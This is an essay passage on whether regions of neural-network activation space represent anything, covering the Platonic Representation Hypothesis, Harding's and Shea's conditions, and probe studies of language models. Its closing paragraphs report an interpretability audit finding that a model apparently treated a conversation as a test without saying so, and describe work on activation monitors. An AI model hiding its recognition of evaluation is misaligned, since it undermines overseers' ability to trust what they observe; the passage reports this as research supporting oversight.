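Researchers have returned to the question of shared structure with large models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues predicted that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For example, a language model would come to arrange captions in much the same way as an image model arranges the matching pictures. Their main evidence was that similarity scores between models rose with capability.

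The rise may partly come from the measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making models wider or deeper can systematically raise similarity scores. Depth matters because researchers often compare many layers and combine the results. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, so the best match can look good by chance.

The correction is based on shuffling (permuting) one model's inputs, so that each caption is paired with a random picture, and recalculating the score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores the models would get without any real correspondence. Only a score clearly above that range is evidence of agreement.

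After the correction, the results depended on the type of measure. The apparent convergence largely disappeared on global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of points. These include Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two complete tables of similarities. Other measures count how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would share only about 1% of these neighbours. Agreement on neighbours remained significant even between models for different types of input, but agreement on the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are close to each other.

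*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two types of measure differ in more than scale. Neighbour measures depend only on which inputs are close, while measures such as CKA depend on how similar the inputs are. The contrast may therefore be between structure and exact geometry rather than local and global agreement. Similarly, in the small example above, each input's nearest neighbour is the same in both networks, although the ranks of the longer distances disagree.

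If large models share neighbours but not distances, this counts against the strongest version of the structural account, in which exact distances carry content that different systems share. O'Brien and Opie's definition requires only some relations to match, and being near neighbours could be one of them. The finding fits Shea's view that inputs can belong together in two networks even if the groups are arranged differently. But shared neighbours aren't evidence of clusters, because points spread evenly over a surface also have nearest neighbours.

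*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* raises a more basic objection: models of different widths have no common activation space, so a claim that they converge is neither true nor false until it specifies which structures to compare and which differences to ignore. Ignoring too many differences makes the comparison uninformative. For example, some measures ignore any difference that an invertible linear transformation could remove. Kornblith and colleagues showed that such a measure can't distinguish two layers if both have at least as many units as there are inputs and the activation patterns in each are linearly independent. With 100 photographs and 1,000 units per layer, it would typically give a perfect score even to two untrained networks. Agreement also applies only to the inputs tested, since two models can arrange one set of photographs identically and another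 set quite differently.

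## Judging whether a region really represents anything

Networks can have matching regions that represent nothing in any of them, so agreement between networks doesn't settle whether a region represents. Philosophers approach the question by setting conditions. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of hidden activity represents a property if it meets three criteria:

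- **Information.** The activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition. They fit Shea's later theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In that theory, a representation is an internal state that has an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and takes part in the processes by which a system performs a function. The function must be a robust behaviour that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. For a trained classifier, the obvious candidate for this function is correct classification.

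### How to test the conditions

Harding tests the first criterion by training a probe to predict the property from hidden activity, then measuring the probe's loss on new inputs. This loss gives a minimum for the mutual information between the activity and the property. Suppose half of the inputs have the property, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it before seeing the activity. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer for every new input, its average loss is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits. The activity must then carry at least 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits of information about the property.

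Information alone can't account for error. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal states still depend on what is in front of them as strongly as anyone else's do, so those states carry just as much information even though the person is making mistakes.

Harding would test whether a network uses information about a property by reducing that information, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activity, so the change has to reduce the information available to every plausible probe. For example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". Without information about which nouns are singular, it should give the two words about equal probability.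 But if the change also damaged information about sentence structure, a mistake would be only weak evidence that BERT uses information about noun number. Mallory similarly distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those the system's operations respond to. Extra units add dimensions of the first kind, but not necessarily of the second.

An activation misrepresents a property if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a label it lacks. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter could change the activation so that the later layers process the word as a noun. If BERT then accepted the sentence, this explanation would probably be right.

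*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the third criterion, misrepresentation. It requires that a state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to use this information, that using it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state be part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman argues that misrepresentation is unnecessary because accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right.

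These examples show that misrepresentation doesn't explain every failure. But every map in them can be wrong, including the second, which is wrong about all the side streets. The third criterion therefore still seems a good test of whether something represents.

### Applying the conditions to each kind of region

NETtalk's vowel cluster meets the first condition, because an activation pattern in that cluster is a good sign that the letter has a vowel sound. The clustering tree doesn't test the second condition. Shea suggests testing a cluster with a "notional lesion", which subtracts from every activation pattern its component in the cluster's direction. The network should then do no better than chance on inputs from that cluster and on new inputs with the same property, while its answers to other inputs should be mostly unaffected.

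In the example network, the lesion has the opposite effect. The centre of the A cluster is (0.85, 0.85), and removing the component in that direction leaves only the difference between the two units' activations. All four labelled points then score between 0.25 and 0.4, so the network puts them all in class A, which is correct for the A inputs but wrong for the B inputs. The two clusters lie on opposite sides of the origin, so the lesion removes the difference between the clusters and the bias of 0.3 determines every answer. A safer test is to move a cluster's points into another cluster and check whether the answers change to match. A cluster meets the third condition if inputs without the property can fall into it, as the clean-shaven man in a scarf did.

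A decision region almost automatically affects the network's answer, because the answer defines the region. This is not enough to show that the network uses the information in the relevant sense, since an untrained network's regions also determine its answers, although nothing has placed the boundary where it separates the classes. After training, the boundary is where it is because that position reduced errors, so the network can be said to use the information, and a misclassified input counts as a misrepresentation. But in the last hidden layer, saying that a decision region represents its class adds little to saying that the classifier is accurate.

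Linear regions have the weakest claim to represent anything. In a large layer, nearly every recorded input may have its own spline code. The codes carry complete information about every property of those inputs, including labels assigned at random. Harding's requirement that the probe succeed on new inputs excludes such cases, because a list of known codes doesn't help with an unfamiliar one. The evidence that the network uses these regions is also weak, since a path between two activations can cross hundreds of linear borders before the output changes much. If only one photograph has reached a region, it is also hard to identify a property that a later input there could lack. Groups of linear regions with similar effects are better candidates, as Black and colleagues suggested.

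### Whether reliable response is enough

The philosopher William Ramsey argues that a state can respond reliably to something without representing it. In a 2017 passage that Yetman quotes, he complains that researchers now count almost any state that causally affects processing as a representation, which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook".

A doorbell illustrates the problem. Pressing the button sends a current through an electromagnet, which moves the hammer. The magnet's state carries information about the button, and the bell's ringing depends on that state. The state can even be wrong, as when a short circuit rings the bell with nobody at the door. But an electrician can explain all of this without mentioning representation.

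One reply appeals to function. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of a rock and a thermometer, which both carry information about temperature, though only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing it. Similarly, Shea argues that units in an untrained network already carry correlational information about many things, and that training can turn it into representation. Through training, the readout comes to respond to a region because that region correlated with a class.

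*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that operations be sensitive to what a state is about and not merely to its position in a space. No hidden layer could literally meet this condition, because the later layers respond only to activations. The appeal to training offers a weaker way to meet it, since training gave the position its effect because of what the position correlated with. Ramsey could answer that an engineer also chose the doorbell's magnet because it responds to current, yet the magnet is still only a relay.

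Function therefore distinguishes trained regions from accidental ones, but it is a fairly weak test of representation. Anyone who accepts it should probably accept that a doorbell represents something too. Ramsey is more sympathetic to map-like representations, where a system uses the relations among several vehicles to work something out. A region that only triggers an answer resembles a relay, whereas an arrangement of points that later layers use to compare or infer would resemble a map. Townsend's colour networks had an arrangement that could be used this way, but nothing showed that the networks used it.

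### What behaviour reveals about the hidden layer

Shea credits Haybron with a different objection: the function a network computes from inputs to outputs doesn't justify claims about what happens inside it, let alone claims about content. Haybron doesn't reject explanations that refer to information stored in a network, but argues that behaviour alone can't establish them.

Yetman gives an analogy. Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she has never gone there from where she is. If she reaches the school, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every route or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. If she fails, she may still have had a good map and met a closed road.

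Shea accepts Haybron's point and draws additional evidence from how networks handle new inputs. But correct answers to new inputs are also behaviour, so they face the same objection. The important part of Shea's case is the internal condition that new inputs fall into existing clusters because of a property they share with the training inputs. Researchers can test whether new inputs fall into those clusters by recording the network's activity, and can test why by changing the inputs.

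### Points or regions as vehicles

Townsend credits Jon Opie with the objection that networks transform activation patterns, not regions. Townsend replies that every point in a region could be a vehicle with the same content. This works but changes the proposal slightly, because Shea and Azhar both assign content to the regions themselves. Shea replies instead that the objection applies to any description above the lowest level, including the description of a computer's voltages as ones and zeros. Whether a higher-level description picks out a cause is a general problem in metaphysics, which also arises for genes, beliefs and computer programs.

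In the example network, if we replace A1's activation point with any other point in class A's decision region, the answer is still A, but if we move it across the boundary, the answer changes. The answer therefore depends on which region the point is in, while the exact output of 0.9998 depends on the point's exact position. So the region is the better vehicle if we want to explain the answer, and the point is better if we want to explain the exact output. Opie's objection is stronger in a network whose later layers use the exact output.

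There is also a reason not to treat a single point in isolation as the vehicle. Harding observes that one activation vector carries no mutual information, because mutual information measures how two things vary together. The vector is informative only as one of the many patterns the layer can produce, together with a way of decoding them.

### Where the content comes from

In Shea's account, a hidden cluster gets its content from the output classes, and so ultimately from the modeller's labels. Even the choice of points to cluster depends on the labels, since the procedure drops misclassified inputs. Shea says this doesn't give networks original intentionality, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Nobody labels a brain's outputs, so something else has to determine content there, and Shea considers three candidates.

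**Evolved function.** Natural selection could give a brain its purposes, as a modeller does for a network in the laboratory. In animal learning, a reward may work like the error signal and get its content from the purpose it evolved to serve. Whether brains have anything like the learning rules of artificial networks is disputed, but Shea's account requires only a system that developed to serve some goal. Shea's example is a set of cells in the frog's retina that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Researchers concluded that the cells were for catching flies partly because their activity makes the frog dart out its tongue. This function narrows down what the cells represent, but may not settle it. If nearly all small, dark, moving things near the frog are edible flies, the cells would help the frog equally well whether they represented flies, food or moving specks.

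**Training history.** A system's history could determine what its states are about. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's swampman, an exact physical copy of a person formed by chance. The network version is a set of random weights that happens to match a trained network's. Both networks would give the same answers, but on this view only the trained one would have content. Shea accepts a role for history and warns that removing it would weaken the reasons for attributing content at all. The objection doesn't apply to ordinary copies of a trained network, because their weights still come from the original training.

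On an informational account, an output represents the property with which it reliably correlates. Shea suggests limiting the candidates to properties of samples the network has actually received, which would avoid some indeterminate contents. In a laboratory, though, the modeller chose those samples, so what the output represents would still depend partly on the modeller's intentions. An animal gets its samples from its surroundings, without any such intentions. But Roche and Sober found that probabilities alone can't solve both the disjunction problem and the problem of distance.

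#### A model trained to predict text

In a language model's first phase of training, the correct answer is the next token in a text. People wrote the text, but they didn't label it for the model. The training objective still supplies a clear standard of success, so it can replace the modeller's labels for some contents. For example, a region of activation space can represent parts of speech if it helps the model predict words by separating nouns from verbs.

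Claims that a region represents something about the world beyond the text are harder to justify. Shea's rule allows a region to represent properties that are causally relevant to the output, and Paris being in France is part of the reason people write that it is. But "Paris is in France" and "people write that Paris is in France" coincide in almost all the training data, so the problem of distance arises for text as it does for pixels.

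Harding describes several proposed solutions. One is conceptual role semantics, on which a state's content depends on its functional relations to other states. To connect that content to the world, this view needs either a separate account of reference or functional roles that extend beyond the model. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose instead that later training gives models tasks that involve the world. Harding avoids the issue by stipulating the task and defining representation relative to it.

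A language model's function is also harder to identify because the first stage of training and later tuning have different objectives. It is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as stabilising a function. Harding adds that selection acts on models too, because people soon stop using unsuccessful ones.

Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that these models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the structure of natural languages or the world. This claim is about what a whole model represents, in the sense that a scientific model represents something. It leaves open what a particular region inside the model might represent.

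### Content as a gloss

Some philosophers doubt that there is any further fact about content to discover. In later work, Frances Egan treats content as a gloss on the theory of a mechanism. She holds that the theory itself specifies which mathematical function the mechanism computes, and that talk of content relates that function to whatever we want to explain. For the example network, the theory would be the weights, the tanh function and the resulting geometry. "This region represents class A" would be a convenient way to connect that geometry with the sorting of photographs.

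This view handles indeterminacy well. If nothing in the network's behaviour or training distinguishes "cat" from "light reflected by a cat", we can use whichever description suits our purpose. Some descriptions still fit the network better than others. For example, whether the vowel cluster tracks vowel sounds or vowel letters depends on where the network places the *u* in "queen". Harding's conditions are therefore useful on either view. A realist takes them as evidence for content, while someone who accepts Egan's view can use them to choose a gloss that will not mislead.

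Eliminativism goes further, claiming in its more radical version that contents don't exist at all and in its milder version that whatever brains contain will look nothing like everyday beliefs. Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon linked connectionism to eliminativism in 1990. Paul and Patricia Churchland held the milder version. Egan argued in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) that connectionism's success would not threaten everyday psychology, even if that psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour.

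Shea argues that much of the motivation for eliminativism comes from assigning contents to individual units, which tends to produce long, strange combinations of properties. Clusters often have familiar contents, such as "vowel" or "animate noun". Shea admits that critics could attribute this to the method, since researchers may have looked only for properties they already had words for. Clustering a wide range of networks without a list of expected categories would be a fairer test.

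Harding also takes seriously an error theory of representation in language models. On that theory, we could explain a model by its numerical operations or its overall task, but every explanation that mentions representations would be false.

### Whether success on new inputs requires content

Shea argues that without content, eliminativists can't explain why a network succeeds on new inputs. The geometry determines every output, but it doesn't explain why the outputs keep being right. To explain that, Shea argues, we have to mention the property that new inputs share with old ones, which amounts to attributing content to the clusters.

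Statistics offers an explanation that doesn't mention content. Suppose a network's hidden layer is already fixed, and training has to set only two readout weights and a bias, each stored in 8 bits. There are 2²⁴ possible readouts. If training uses 10,000 examples drawn independently from the same source as later inputs, then with 99% probability the error rate on the examples is within

√(ln(2 × 2²⁴ / 0.01) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.033

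of the error rate on later inputs, whichever readout training selects. A readout with 2% errors in training would make at most about 5.3% errors afterwards. The calculation is the same whether the classes are faces, vowels or anything else.

But this type of explanation is often too weak for a whole network. For a network with a million 8-bit weights, the same formula gives a margin of about 17, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. As Yetman notes, Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks can often memorise large sets of random data. A network that has memorised random labels has no basis for predicting new ones. The same design may generalise well with real labels, so a count of its possible settings can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation has to be that real inputs with the same label have something in common, which training tends to find.

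This supports the first half of Shea's argument, that an explanation of generalisation has to mention some structure in the inputs, which the hidden geometry alone doesn't supply. The second half is less secure. We can say that faces share a certain property, that this property makes their activation points fall in one region, and that the readout therefore labels them correctly. This explains the success using only correlations and causes, without needing to add that the region represents the property.

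Content mainly adds a standard of correctness for the hidden layer itself. If the bearded-face region represents beards, putting the man in a scarf there is a mistake in that layer, even though the final answer is right. A purely statistical account can record the same event as an unusual input in the region, but it gives no grounds for calling it an error before the output. Content also lets us make short predictions in ordinary terms, such as that scarves will cause trouble. Someone who accepts Egan's view can claim these advantages too, so Shea's argument is stronger against abandoning talk of content than against treating it as a gloss.

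### The debate about language models

For language models, the alternative explanation to representation is often memorisation. Yetman argues that a model that was only a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and answers, would fail on inputs unlike those it had already received. Two experiments with Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, count against memorisation. In the first, the model made legal moves 99.99% of the time. In the second, researchers trained it again without a quarter of the possible games, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on the full range of games.

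In the second experiment, a GPT model received 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, then had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers reassigned the codes but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it fell to 13%. The model's success therefore depended on relations between the colours and not just on familiar pairs. A structural account of content requires this kind of dependence, but the test measured only the model's answers, not the arrangement of its hidden activity.

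Critics have suggested that language models retrieve answers approximately, by sorting inputs into buckets of similar cases. Yetman replies that these buckets would be representations of input features, and notes that they are typically regions of a feature space, so the reply applies to clusters and decision regions. But the reply is too strong, because an untrained network also sorts inputs into buckets. A bucket must meet the other conditions to count as a representation, and approximate retrieval doesn't guarantee that it does.

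Yetman agrees that behaviour can't settle the matter and recommends probes and interventions. But probe results can be misleading. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the hidden activity of the language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements, rather than truth itself.

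Even a reliable probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes, though *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that interventions can help to settle this. In Othello-GPT, for example, probes can decode whether a given square holds a black tile, and when researchers altered the corresponding activity, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence of representation than either the model's legal moves or the probes alone. It supports the claim that the model represents the state of the game, but it doesn't show that regions rather than directions carry that information.

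Some newer tools describe hidden activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model appeared to treat a conversation as a test without saying so. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains information about the activation, but the description may still be false, and the model being studied may not use that information. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

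Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It clusters the activations at each layer, mainly to find and discard clusters that give poor readings. The final readout is a single linear map for the whole layer, so the clusters improve the measurement without themselves representing the concepts.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that could help AI safety work within about 18 months. The team is concerned that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The team therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect internal activations directly.
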